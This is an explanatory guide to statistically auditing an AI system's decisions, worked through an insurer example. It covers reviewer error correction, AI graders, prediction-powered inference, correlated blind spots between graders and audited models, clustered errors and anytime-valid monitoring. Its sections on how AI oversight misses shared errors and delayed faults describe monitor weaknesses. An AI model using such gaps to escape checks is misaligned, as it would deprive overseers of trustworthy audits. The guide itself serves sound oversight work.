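The rule of three also changes. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, a clean sample of n cases gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3.75/n instead of 3/n. But even if every decision were correct, reviewers with a specificity of 98% would have only about a two in a billion chance of returning a clean sample of 1,000 cases, so a clean result would suggest that they had stopped reading closely.

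### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the insurer knows its reviewers' sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), it can work back from the share of cases they flag, f, to the true error rate, p. Reviewers flag a share Se of the wrong outputs and a share 1 − Sp of the correct ones:

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives f = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp), and therefore:

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

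For the insurer, the corrected rate is (0.0281 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 1.04%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for an AI model's failure rate and notes that it assumes the reviewer does better than random guessing. If the reviewer guesses at random, the denominator is zero.

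In practice, the insurer has to estimate both rates by testing its reviewers on cases with known answers. Suppose they pass 490 of 500 decisions known to be correct. The estimated specificity is 98%, with an exact 95% interval from about 96.4% to 99.0%. If the true specificity is 99.0%, the corrected error rate is 2.3%, or 2,300 errors a month. If it is 96.4%, the corrected rate is negative, which means the reviewers' own mistakes could account for every finding and the system may have made no errors.

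Sensitivity matters much less than specificity because it affects only the 10 wrong decisions, while specificity affects the 990 correct ones. If sensitivity were 60% instead of 80%, the corrected rate would be 1.4%, and if it were 95%, the rate would be 0.9%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. With n cases in the audit, m₀ test cases known to be correct and m₁ known to be wrong, it is:

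variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 1,000 readings, 500 correct test cases and 100 wrong ones, the standard error is 1.04 percentage points, as large as the error rate. A perfect reviewer would have a standard error of 0.32 points. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 58% of the variance, and uncertainty about sensitivity for less than 1%. Even if the insurer knew both rates exactly, the standard error would be 0.67 points, so the 1,000 readings would be only as precise as about 230 by a perfect reviewer.

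### Criteria, second readers and adjudication

The insurer therefore gains more by preventing false findings than by correcting for them afterwards. It can start with written criteria. Two reviewers deciding whether a refusal was "reasonable" will apply different standards. They are less likely to disagree if they have to answer whether the policy covers the treatment for this diagnosis, and whether the file contained proof of the earlier treatment that the policy requires.

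Two reviewers can read each case without seeing each other's verdict. If both have the rates above and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both flag about 7 decisions in 1,000 and disagree about 42. A third, more senior reviewer settles the disagreements, a step called adjudication. If the third reviewer is always right, the three catch 96% of errors and wrongly flag 0.04% of correct decisions.

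Each case now takes just over two readings, so the insurer can cover about 490 cases a month instead of 1,000. The standard error of its estimate still falls to 0.48 points, less than half its value after the Rogan–Gladen correction, so when errors are this rare, it is better to read fewer cases more reliably.

Having two reviewers check each case exposes a mistake only if they don't both make it. If both misread an ambiguous policy clause in the same way, they agree, and the case never goes to the third reviewer. The insurer should therefore also send the third reviewer a small random sample of the cases on which the first two agreed.

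Auditors often report the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, but this figure is almost always high when errors are rare. The two reviewers above agree on 95.8% of decisions. If each had flagged 2.8% of decisions at random, they would still have agreed on 94.5%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here it is 0.23, because the reviewers disagree about most of the cases that either of them flags. To reach 0.80 at the insurer's error rate, each reviewer would need a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 99.9%.

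### The AI-HEALS review plan

A trial at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing combines several of these safeguards. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for AI-HEALS, a chatbot that answers health questions from patients who have had a blocked heart artery reopened. The trial has enrolled 86 patients aged 18 to 59, half of whom get the chatbot for three months.

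Under one chatbot's review protocol, trained researchers read every conversation log daily. Each week, two independent clinical experts also review a random 20% of the chatbot's answers, using a rubric that covers clinical accuracy, completeness, safety and clarity. The protocol requires a kappa (a measure of agreement between raters) of at least 0.80, and a third reviewer, a senior clinician, settles disagreements.

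The daily reading is an important safeguard because the system cannot alert clinicians when a patient describes dangerous symptoms. Patients are told to call a doctor or the emergency number instead of relying on the chatbot. After a single critical error, such as advising a patient to stop taking antiplatelet medicine, the team suspends the question-and-answer function until they have fixed and retested it. The team also suspends the relevant part of the system if the same lesser error occurs three times in a week, or if more than 5% of the answers in a routine spot check are inaccurate or inappropriate.

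If all 43 patients asked one question a week, the minimum the protocol expects, the experts' weekly random sample would contain about nine answers. One poor answer would be 11% of the sample, so the 5% limit would in effect allow none. A kappa calculated from nine answers would also be very uncertain. But the sample could also test the daily readers. Any error the experts find in an answer the daily readers had passed is evidence about the sensitivity of the daily check, and this evidence would accumulate over the months. The protocol describes a plan, and the team has not yet reported how many errors either check found.

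### Testing reviewers with known errors

The insurer can measure its reviewers' accuracy directly by slipping decisions with known errors into their queue. If they catch 40 of 50, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with an exact 95% interval of 66% to 90%. The insurer also needs test decisions known to be correct, and far more of them than incorrect ones. With the figures used above, the variance formula gives the most precise result at about 33 correct test cases for every incorrect one.

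Real cases that adjudicators have already settled make the best tests, because invented errors tend to be easier to spot. The insurer should spread the tests over several months. Reviewers who meet 50 errors in a queue that normally contains 10 may look harder than usual, which would make their measured sensitivity too high. The insurer also has to remove the test cases before it calculates an error rate or writes to any patients.

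### How an AI's verdict changes an auditor's

If possible, reviewers should make their own decision before seeing the AI's. For a claim, the insurer can show the reviewer the file, record the reviewer's decision and only then reveal the AI's. If the output is a summary or a letter, the reviewer has to read it, but the insurer can still hide the risk tier, the other reviewer's verdict and any score from an AI grader.

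*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when Headway, a US network of mental health clinicians, began showing its auditors AI verdicts. Ten licensed therapists audited clinicians' notes from patients' first appointments, passing or failing each note on 13 items, such as trauma history and safety planning. From April to July 2025, they reviewed 9,711 notes without AI help. In August and September, they reviewed 2,677 notes with a verdict and a short explanation from Claude Sonnet 4 on screen for every item.

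The average pass rate rose by about 2% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.2%), but individual auditors' pass rates, apparently measured item by item, changed by anything from −35% to +35%. The pass rate hardly changed where an auditor agreed with the AI less than 90% of the time, and the large changes came where agreement was above 90%. For example, auditors passed fewer treatment plans and more trauma histories than before, with very high agreement on both.

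These changes could mean that the auditors became either more accurate or less accurate. Clinicians may mention a patient's trauma in several parts of a note, so the AI may have pointed auditors to passages they used to miss. Or the auditors may have deferred to the AI when it was wrong. McLeod and colleagues had no independent experts to judge which verdicts were right. Headway introduced the tool for everyone at once instead of randomising who got it, so the notes may also have changed between the two periods. The researchers include Headway staff.

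The accuracy a reviewer needs depends heavily on the error rate. Before starting, each auditor had to match expert verdicts on at least 90% of items in a set of practice notes. A reviewer who wrongly flagged 10% of correct decisions could pass such a test, but in 1,000 of the insurer's decisions that reviewer would report about 99 false errors and at most 10 real ones.

A 2-point shift in reviewers' pass rates would be larger than the insurer's entire error rate. The time saved was small compared with that risk. The average review fell from 8.77 minutes to 8.06, which would save the insurer about 12 hours a month on 1,000 readings. McLeod and colleagues suggest that future studies delay showing the AI's recommendation and have blinded experts settle cases where the auditor and the AI disagree.

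### Letting an AI grader read everything

An AI grader could read all 100,000 of the insurer's decisions, which would remove sampling error but leave the grader's own mistakes. If it flagged 3.0% of the month's decisions, an ordinary confidence interval based on 100,000 grades would run from 2.9% to 3.1%, well above the true rate of 1.04%. The interval estimates how often the grader flags decisions, so grading more of them would narrow it without bringing it closer to the true rate.

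Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. At most levels of true accuracy, the interval estimated for accuracy from the raw grades almost never contained the true value. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, which used 200 human-labelled cases to measure the grader's error rates, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time.

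A grader's scores can also correlate well with human scores and still be biased. *EuroExec* (2026) tested AI models on decisions that European executives face and had DeepSeek v4-Pro grade the answers alongside human experts. The grader's scores correlated more strongly with the experts' scores than the experts' scores did with one another. But the grader scored the best models too high and the worst too low, and this wider spread strengthened the correlation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that graders in medical coding have confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled past illnesses, errors that made the audited models look better than they were.

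Correcting for a grader's mistakes becomes harder when auditors reuse one set of test cases. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the audited outputs contain more or fewer errors than the test cases did, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when they change. Fiedler compared how accurately two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49 points.

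The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by so small a number magnifies any mismatch. An insurer comparing two suppliers' systems should therefore have humans label a separate sample from each. Fiedler recommends that reports state the grader's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, describe how the auditors measured them, and make weaker claims when the grader is poor.

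Auditors are also sometimes better off without the grader. Lee and colleagues worked out when using a fixed number of human verdicts to correct a grader gives a more precise estimate than using those verdicts alone. By their formula, at the insurer's error rate of 1.04%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 99% for each to improve the estimate. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, and none was accurate enough to improve on human verdicts alone. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

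### Prediction-powered inference

A more flexible way to combine the two kinds of verdict is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from a long-standing method in survey sampling. The grader reads every output, humans read a random subset, and the auditors use the subset to measure the average gap between them:

estimate = grader's rate on all outputs + (human rate − grader's rate) on the subset

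Suppose the AI grader flags 3.0% of all decisions as wrong. On a random subset of 1,000, it flags 3.1%, while human reviewers find that 1.2% are wrong. The estimated error rate for all decisions is 3.0% + (1.2% − 3.1%) = 1.1%.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is. Because the subset is random, the grader flags on average the same share of it as of the whole month, so its two rates cancel out and leave only the human rate. The grader can still make the estimate more precise, because its flags show whether the subset has a higher or lower share of suspicious decisions than the whole month. Here the share was slightly higher, so the estimate is slightly below 1.2%.

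How steady the estimate is depends on how often the grader and the humans disagree. Suppose the grader caught 10 of the 12 errors the humans found in the subset and wrongly flagged 21 correct decisions. The 23 disagreements give the estimate a standard error of 0.48 percentage points, so the insurer would have done better to use the human verdicts alone, which give a standard error of 0.34 points.

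*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a setting, λ, that controls how much weight the grader gets:

estimate = human rate on the subset + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on the subset)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human verdicts. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). The auditors choose the value that minimizes the variance. In this example that value is about 0.32, which gives an estimate of 1.17% with a standard error of 0.30 percentage points.

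*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a grader reduces the number of human readings needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in human verdicts that the grader's verdicts explain. In the example R² is 0.26, so about 740 human readings with the grader would give an estimate as precise as 1,000 without it. If the grader still caught 10 of the 12 errors but raised only 2 false alarms, R² would be 0.69 and about 310 readings would be enough. When errors are rare, an insurer that wants to save reviewers' time should first reduce its grader's false alarms.

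The method adjusts the grader's results to match the human reviewers', so the reviewers' mistakes carry over into the estimate. If their specificity is 98%, they will report a rate of 2.8%, and the estimate will be close to that. Second readings and adjudication are therefore most needed for the subset that humans review, and those reviewers should not see the grader's verdicts. If they did, they might become more likely to agree with the grader, which would shrink the measured gap even if the grader were wrong.

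### Sending humans the doubtful cases

Prediction-powered inference spreads the human readings evenly over all outputs. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, concentrate them where the grader is least certain. Applied to an audit, the method has four steps:

1. The grader gives each output a verdict, g, which is 1 for wrong and 0 for right, and a measure of its uncertainty.
2. The auditors give each output a selection probability, π, that rises with the uncertainty, scaled so that the expected number of readings fits their budget.
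3. A human reads the selected outputs and gives each a verdict, h.
4. The auditors add up the grader's verdicts on all N outputs and correct the total, weighting each disagreement by one over its selection probability.

estimate = (1/N) × [Σ g over all outputs + Σ (h − g)/π over the outputs that humans read]

The weights keep the estimate unbiased, as in any risk-based sample. Zrnic and Candès prove that the estimate's variance is smallest when an output's selection probability is proportional to the typical size of the grader's error on similar outputs. For yes-or-no verdicts, this size is the square root of the grader's error rate on those outputs.

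In the example above, the insurer's grader would disagree with humans on about 2,300 of the month's decisions. Suppose 2,000 of these are among the 10,000 decisions where the grader's confidence is lowest (a rate of 20%) and 300 are among the other 90,000 (0.33%). The best split of 1,000 readings is then about 463 from the low-confidence group and 537 from the rest. This lowers the standard error from 0.48 points with even selection to 0.30.

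Sending humans almost nothing but doubtful cases would make the estimate less precise. If the insurer took 950 of its readings from the doubtful group and 50 from the confident one, the standard error would rise to 0.75 points, because each disagreement in the confident group would represent 1,800 decisions.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on three datasets. In a survey about Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 US election, it needed over 85% fewer responses than a random sample analysed without a model, and about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference with random selection. The savings may be smaller for an insurer, because opinions on Biden were split far more evenly than an insurer's decisions are between right and wrong. When the researchers trained the model on only 10 responses, its uncertainty scores were so poor that using them to choose people could do worse than choosing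 at random. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* reports the same result with a poorly trained model on post-election survey data. As a safeguard, Zrnic and Candès mix their rule with uniform random selection, which limits the weight of any one disagreement.

### When the grader shares the AI's blind spots

An AI grader is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If one model wrongly accepts a share a of false claims and another a share b, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then:

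share of false claims that both accept = ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both models accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' written answers, this rises to 2.1%, about four times as often. If the first model also makes every mistake the second one makes, it rises to 5%, and comparing the two models reveals none of the second one's mistakes.

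The researchers tested 15 models from five families on pairs of opposite claims, one true and one false. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The share would be much lower for the insurer, since few of its decisions are wrong to begin with. But a grader checking another model's own output may share more mistakes with that model than two models judging the same fixed claims share with each other.

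A common remedy for correlated errors is to use a grader from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this some support, finding that errors correlate more strongly between models from the same developer. Gorbett and colleagues found that the practical benefit was small. Using models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the correlation, so an insurer should not accept a weaker grader merely because it comes from another company.

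Better models may not solve the problem either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Adding graders also helps less than it would if their judgments were independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

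Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that AI graders of quite different design can make the same errors. They compared Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, with three language models that reason before they answer. All four applied the same written criteria to outputs that humans had already judged. On the verdicts where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may come from the human labels, because raters can follow conventions that the written criteria leave out.

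Rao and Callison-Burch also tried passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model. Even with the most favourable thresholds, this improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader. An insurer that wants to catch its grader's mistakes should send the uncertain cases to people instead of a second grader.

A grader's contradictions can reveal some of its errors without human help. The insurer could ask the grader separately whether a refusal complied with the policy and whether the refusal breached it. If the grader answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use this idea to calculate a minimum rate of error shared by two models. This calculation misses any case in which both models consistently give the wrong answer, and models that rarely contradict themselves can still make many such mistakes.

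Prediction-powered inference still gives the right error rate on average when the grader shares the AI's blind spots, provided humans review a random subset, because the difference between the human and grader results includes the errors the grader missed. In the insurer's example, the grader missed 2 of the 12 errors in the subset, which suggests about 200 missed errors in the month, but the estimate doesn't show which patients they affect. Active inference works less well because the grader is usually confident in cases where it shares the AI's blind spots, so humans seldom review them.

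Human reviewers who read only the insurer's file can miss whatever it leaves out. For part of the random subset, the insurer could ask the treating doctor for the patient's full notes and have a reviewer judge the decision again using those notes.

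## Clustered errors, changing systems and repeated audits

The formulas so far assume that each reading is independent evidence, that the system stays the same, and that auditors test it only once. These assumptions rarely hold for AI systems in use. One faulty template can produce hundreds of identical mistakes, suppliers update their models, and auditors come back every month.

### The design effect

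Suppose the insurer writes its refusal letters from templates, and one template gives the wrong deadline for appeals. A reviewer who has read one letter from that template learns almost nothing from reading nine more.

Statisticians describe this likeness with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if outputs in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if a whole group is always right or wrong together. To see what ρ does to an audit, take a group of m outputs, each with a variance of v = p(1 − p). The variance of the group's error count is the sum of the m variances plus ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

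variance of a group's errors = mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the outputs were independent, the variance would be mv. The factor in brackets is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of independent readings that would give as much information as the clustered sample. It equals the number of readings divided by the design effect. For 1,000 outputs in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the effective sample size is about 270. The insurer's standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.62 points.

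| Group size | Correlation | Design effect | Effective size of 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 20.9 | 48 |

If the insurer draws single decisions at random from March's log, the ordinary formula holds for March's error rate, however the errors are grouped. The design effect matters when auditors draw whole groups, such as every decision in a batch, or when they use March's sample to predict later months. Suppose 100 templates produced March's decisions, and each template's decisions are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A random sample of 1,000 decisions then contains about 10 from each template, and as evidence about next year's templates it is closer to 100 observations than to 1,000.

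Even a weak correlation between answers to the same prompt can make a sample much less informative. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. One comparison between prompts had a design effect of 3.83, so 100 answers were worth about 26 independent ones. With 20 answers per prompt, a correlation of 0.15 is enough to produce a design effect of that size. Grouping by prompt made comparisons between the models more precise, because every model had answered the same prompts and differences between prompts largely cancelled out. For the same reason, an insurer choosing between two suppliers should test both on the same cases.

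With only a few groups, auditors can't tell how much groups vary, so they need a further correction. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t comes from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. In simulations with 20 people who had each written about 30 texts, intervals adjusted only for the design effect contained the true value 93.0% of the time, and the further correction raised this to 94.7%. With five groups, the correction halves the effective sample size. If all 1,000 of the insurer's readings came from five templates, as in the last row of the table, the corrected effective sample size would be about 24.

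Auditors can also measure the clustering in their own results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error for tests of language models. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of results in the same group. The term is positive if both results are above or both are below the average, and negative otherwise. Suppose the insurer reads 100 groups of 10 and finds 10 errors. If each error is in a different group, the standard error stays at about 0.3 percentage points. If all 10 are in one group, it rises to 1.0 percentage point, as large as the estimated error rate.

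A clean sample contains no errors, so auditors can't use it to measure clustering and have to take the correlation from earlier audits. In the worst case, where each group is entirely right or entirely wrong, 1,000 clean readings in groups of 10 give an upper bound on the error rate of 3% instead of 0.3%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers at the 95% level if the trials are roughly independent. If the 520 prompts were really 52 ideas in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to only about 141 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 needed to rule out that rate.

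### Tracing outputs with the same cause

Clustering makes estimates less precise but errors easier to correct. If the faulty template produced 60 letters in the month, a random sample of 1,000 has a 45% chance of containing at least one of them. Once a reviewer recognises the cause, the insurer can search the log for the template's identifier and correct all 60.

Financial auditors can do the same under the standard published by IAASA. When errors share a feature, such as a location or period of time, the auditor may identify and examine every item with that feature. According to the standard, such errors may be intentional and a sign of fraud.

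One error can be enough to start a search for similar ones, because it shows that the system can fail in that way. Kaur similarly argues that if testers can reproduce a harmful output, they have shown that the model is capable of it, whereas a clean test of any size would have been weak evidence that it was not. Whether a search is worthwhile depends on the error's likely cause. A wrong deadline in a template will recur, but a search prompted by a reviewer's disagreement with one finely balanced medical judgement may find no other errors.

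The insurer must estimate its error rate from the random sample alone and list the traced cases separately for correction. Suppose it found 10 errors in 1,000 random readings, then traced 59 more errors from one of them. Adding those 59 to the sample would raise the reported error rate from 1% to 6.5% (69 errors in 1,059 readings).

### When the system changes

An audit of last quarter's decisions describes the system as it was that quarter. Since then, the supplier may have updated the model, the insurer may have rewritten its instructions or begun covering a new group of patients, and staff may have changed how they use the output.

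Auditors do not always know that a system has changed. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, worked with the team that oversees AI at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). UCSF uses an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes for doctors to edit. Updates to the product often arrive unannounced, with little information about their effects. The researchers examined notes from the rheumatology department for 60 days on either side of one known update. The new drafts were shorter and structured differently, and doctors made fewer edits to reorganise them or cut needless material. A sample of edits from before the update would have poorly represented the drafts doctors received afterwards.

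### Pooling samples across versions

The insurer can pool its monthly samples from both versions to estimate the error rate over the past year, weighting each month by its number of decisions. This works because the population is all of the year's decisions, whichever version made them. Older samples help estimate the current version's error rate only if the rate has barely changed.

Suppose the insurer read 1,000 random decisions before an update and 1,000 after it. The estimate from the newer sample alone has a standard error of about 0.32 points. Pooling the two samples lowers this to 0.23 points but biases the estimate by half of any change in the error rate. The lower standard error and the bias offset each other when the rate has changed by about 0.45 points, for example from 1.04% to 1.5%. A test comparing the two samples at the 5% level would miss a change of that size about five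 times in six, so finding "no significant difference" is a poor reason to pool them.

Running past requests through both versions is a better check. If the two versions disagree on 0.1% of the requests, their error rates across the whole set can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. This check covers only the kinds of request the insurer has already received, so it would miss errors the new version makes on requests for a drug that came onto the market last week.

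### How delay limits correction

Suppose an update on the first of the month introduces a fault that makes 1% of decisions wrong, or about 33 a day. If the insurer waits until the end of the month to draw its 1,000 cases, about 1,000 patients will have received a wrong decision before the review starts. If its reviewers instead read a random 33 of the previous day's decisions each day, they will read almost the same number in total but see the first example of the fault after three or four days on average, when about 120 patients have been affected. They must still recognise that example as a new fault rather than one of the system's usual errors.

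Quick reviews miss evidence from appeals and later diagnoses, which have not yet come in. The insurer could judge each file immediately and recheck some after a few months.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a fault that was clustered and slow to be discovered. On 5 August, a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for longer inputs, where the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared.

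The bad answers were concentrated among certain users, because once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Anthropic's coding tool had at least one message misrouted. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Two other bugs overlapped with this one and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Reviewers of an audit sample could have seen the pattern only if the sample recorded which server produced each answer.

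### Testing more than once

The insurer might test every month whether its error rate has risen above 1%, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. Each month has a 95% chance of passing without a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in twelve independent months is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The insurer could make each test stricter. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 5%/12, or about 0.4%, the chance of any false alarm over the year stays below 5%. But the insurer would have to decide on twelve tests in advance, and each test would be less likely to detect a real problem.

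False alarms also become more likely when auditors keep adding cases to one sample and check the result as they go. If they continue without limit until an ordinary test gives an alarm, they are certain to get one eventually, even if the system meets its standard.

### Testing by betting

A newer kind of test lets auditors check the results as often as they like. It treats the audit as a series of bets against the claim being tested, in this case that no more than 1% of decisions are wrong.

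A sceptic starts with an imaginary $1. Before each random reading, she bets everything that the true rate is higher, say 2%. If the decision turns out to be wrong, her money is multiplied by 0.02/0.01, so it doubles. If the decision is right, it is multiplied by 0.98/0.99, so she loses about 1% of it. When exactly 1% of decisions are wrong, she should on average break even:

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1

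If the error rate is below 1%, she loses money on average. So if the claim is true, no rule for when to stop can give her an expected total above $1. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because if it were higher, she could stop at $20 and expect to finish with more than $1. This result, called Ville's inequality, means that the insurer can check her total after every reading and raise the alarm when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

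Her total is an e-value, a number that cannot be negative and that averages at most 1 if the claim is true. If the reviewers find their fifth error on the 100th reading, the e-value is 2⁵ × (0.98/0.99)⁹⁵, or about 12, which is below the 20 needed for an alarm. A sixth error within the next 20 readings would take it past 20. In a single test planned for 100 readings, five errors would have been enough, since a system with a 1% error rate produces five or more only 0.3% of the time. Being able to check the total at any time therefore requires some extra readings. If the true rate were 3%, the sceptic would need about 300 readings on average to reach an alarm.

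The bet is fair only if the next output read has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, whatever the reviewers have already found. Random draws from a large log come close to meeting this condition. If reviewers find an error and then read the rest of its batch, the condition fails because errors cluster.

### Auditing the groups that look worst

Auditors often want to follow an error to similar cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) makes this possible with a test of the stronger claim that the system meets a standard of accuracy in every group that makes up at least a set share of cases, such as 5%. The auditor picks a suspect group, reads a case drawn at random from it, updates the e-value and then picks the next group based on all the verdicts so far. If the claim is true, every group meets the standard, so no choice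 of groups makes the e-value grow on average. The auditor can therefore change groups and stop at any time without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

For example, if the insurer's supplier claimed that no sizeable group had an error rate above 1%, an auditor could bet on the high-risk tier, which makes up 5% of decisions. With a bet designed for the tier's 8% error rate, the auditor would need about 40 readings on average to reject the claim.

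The paper also tests the auditor's opposite claim, that the search will settle on a failing group within a budget of m readings. If the test rejects this claim, the system passes the audit. The researchers prove that the auditor has to wait for the budget to run out. Until then, the search might still succeed, so no valid test can reject the claim more often than its false-alarm rate. Passing is evidence that no group is failing only if the auditor's method would be sure to find a failing group given enough readings.

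The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated model that did badly on chemistry. The adaptive auditor was a program that retrained a small neural network after each verdict to predict where the model would fail. It detected the weakness more often than auditors who followed a fixed plan. An auditor who knew the weak group in advance sometimes needed only 15 to 25 readings. The fixed plans often ended with a pass even though the model was failing in chemistry. Those passes correctly described the particular audits, but a reader could easily have taken them to mean that the model was sound.

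The second experiment used real data from a language model that had searched 81 clinical notes for information in 28 categories, such as housing and substance use. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. With the standard set at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without advance information about which they were. It again detected the failure more often than the fixed plans.

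This kind of audit does not give an error rate for the whole system, because the auditor deliberately looks for bad cases. It also does not need to identify the worst group or measure how bad that group is. A failing group smaller than the chosen minimum may go undetected, and the guarantee assumes that the auditor's verdicts are correct. The experiments used accuracy standards of 83% and 85% and an automated auditor, so they do not show how well human auditors would choose their bets. At the insurer's error rates, a group only slightly worse than the standard could take thousands of readings to detect.

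### Watching for a change

A sceptic who bets against a good system for a long time loses nearly all her money. If only 0.5% of decisions were wrong, her $1 would typically shrink to about a tenth of a cent after 1,000 readings. If the system then got worse, she would need many more readings only to recover her losses.

The monitor that Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues tested on the UCSF notes avoids this by starting a new $1 bet at every observation and adding up all the bets. It also has a different guarantee. If the alarm is set at $1,000, the monitor runs for at least 1,000 observations on average before a false alarm, so the threshold should depend on how many false alarms the hospital can tolerate. The guarantee is approximate in their version because it compares new notes with a small set from before any change, but 30 such notes were enough in their tests.

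The monitor also learns what to bet on as notes arrive. Versions that learned this way detected changes in restaurant reviews, bird photographs and the clinical notes faster than most versions with a fixed measure. One version used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the notes. The hospital's team found this version more useful because the questions suggested what had changed. An alarm does not necessarily mean that the system has got worse, and many of the rheumatologists thought the update had improved their notes.

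### Risk-limiting financial audits

Betting can also tell auditors when they have read enough. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, adapted the idea from election audits, in which officials check ballots until they have strong evidence for the announced result. A financial auditor wants to estimate what share of a company's recorded money is misstated, to within a chosen margin and with a chosen level of confidence. The audit runs as follows:

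1. The auditor draws a transaction at random, with a chance proportional to its recorded value, and finds out how much of it is misstated.
2. A separate bet runs against every possible answer, such as 1%, 2% or 3% misstated. The result changes the money in each bet.
3. The auditor rules out any answer whose bet has reached $20. The remaining answers form a 95% confidence interval.
4. If the interval is narrower than the chosen margin, the auditor stops. Otherwise the auditor draws another transaction.

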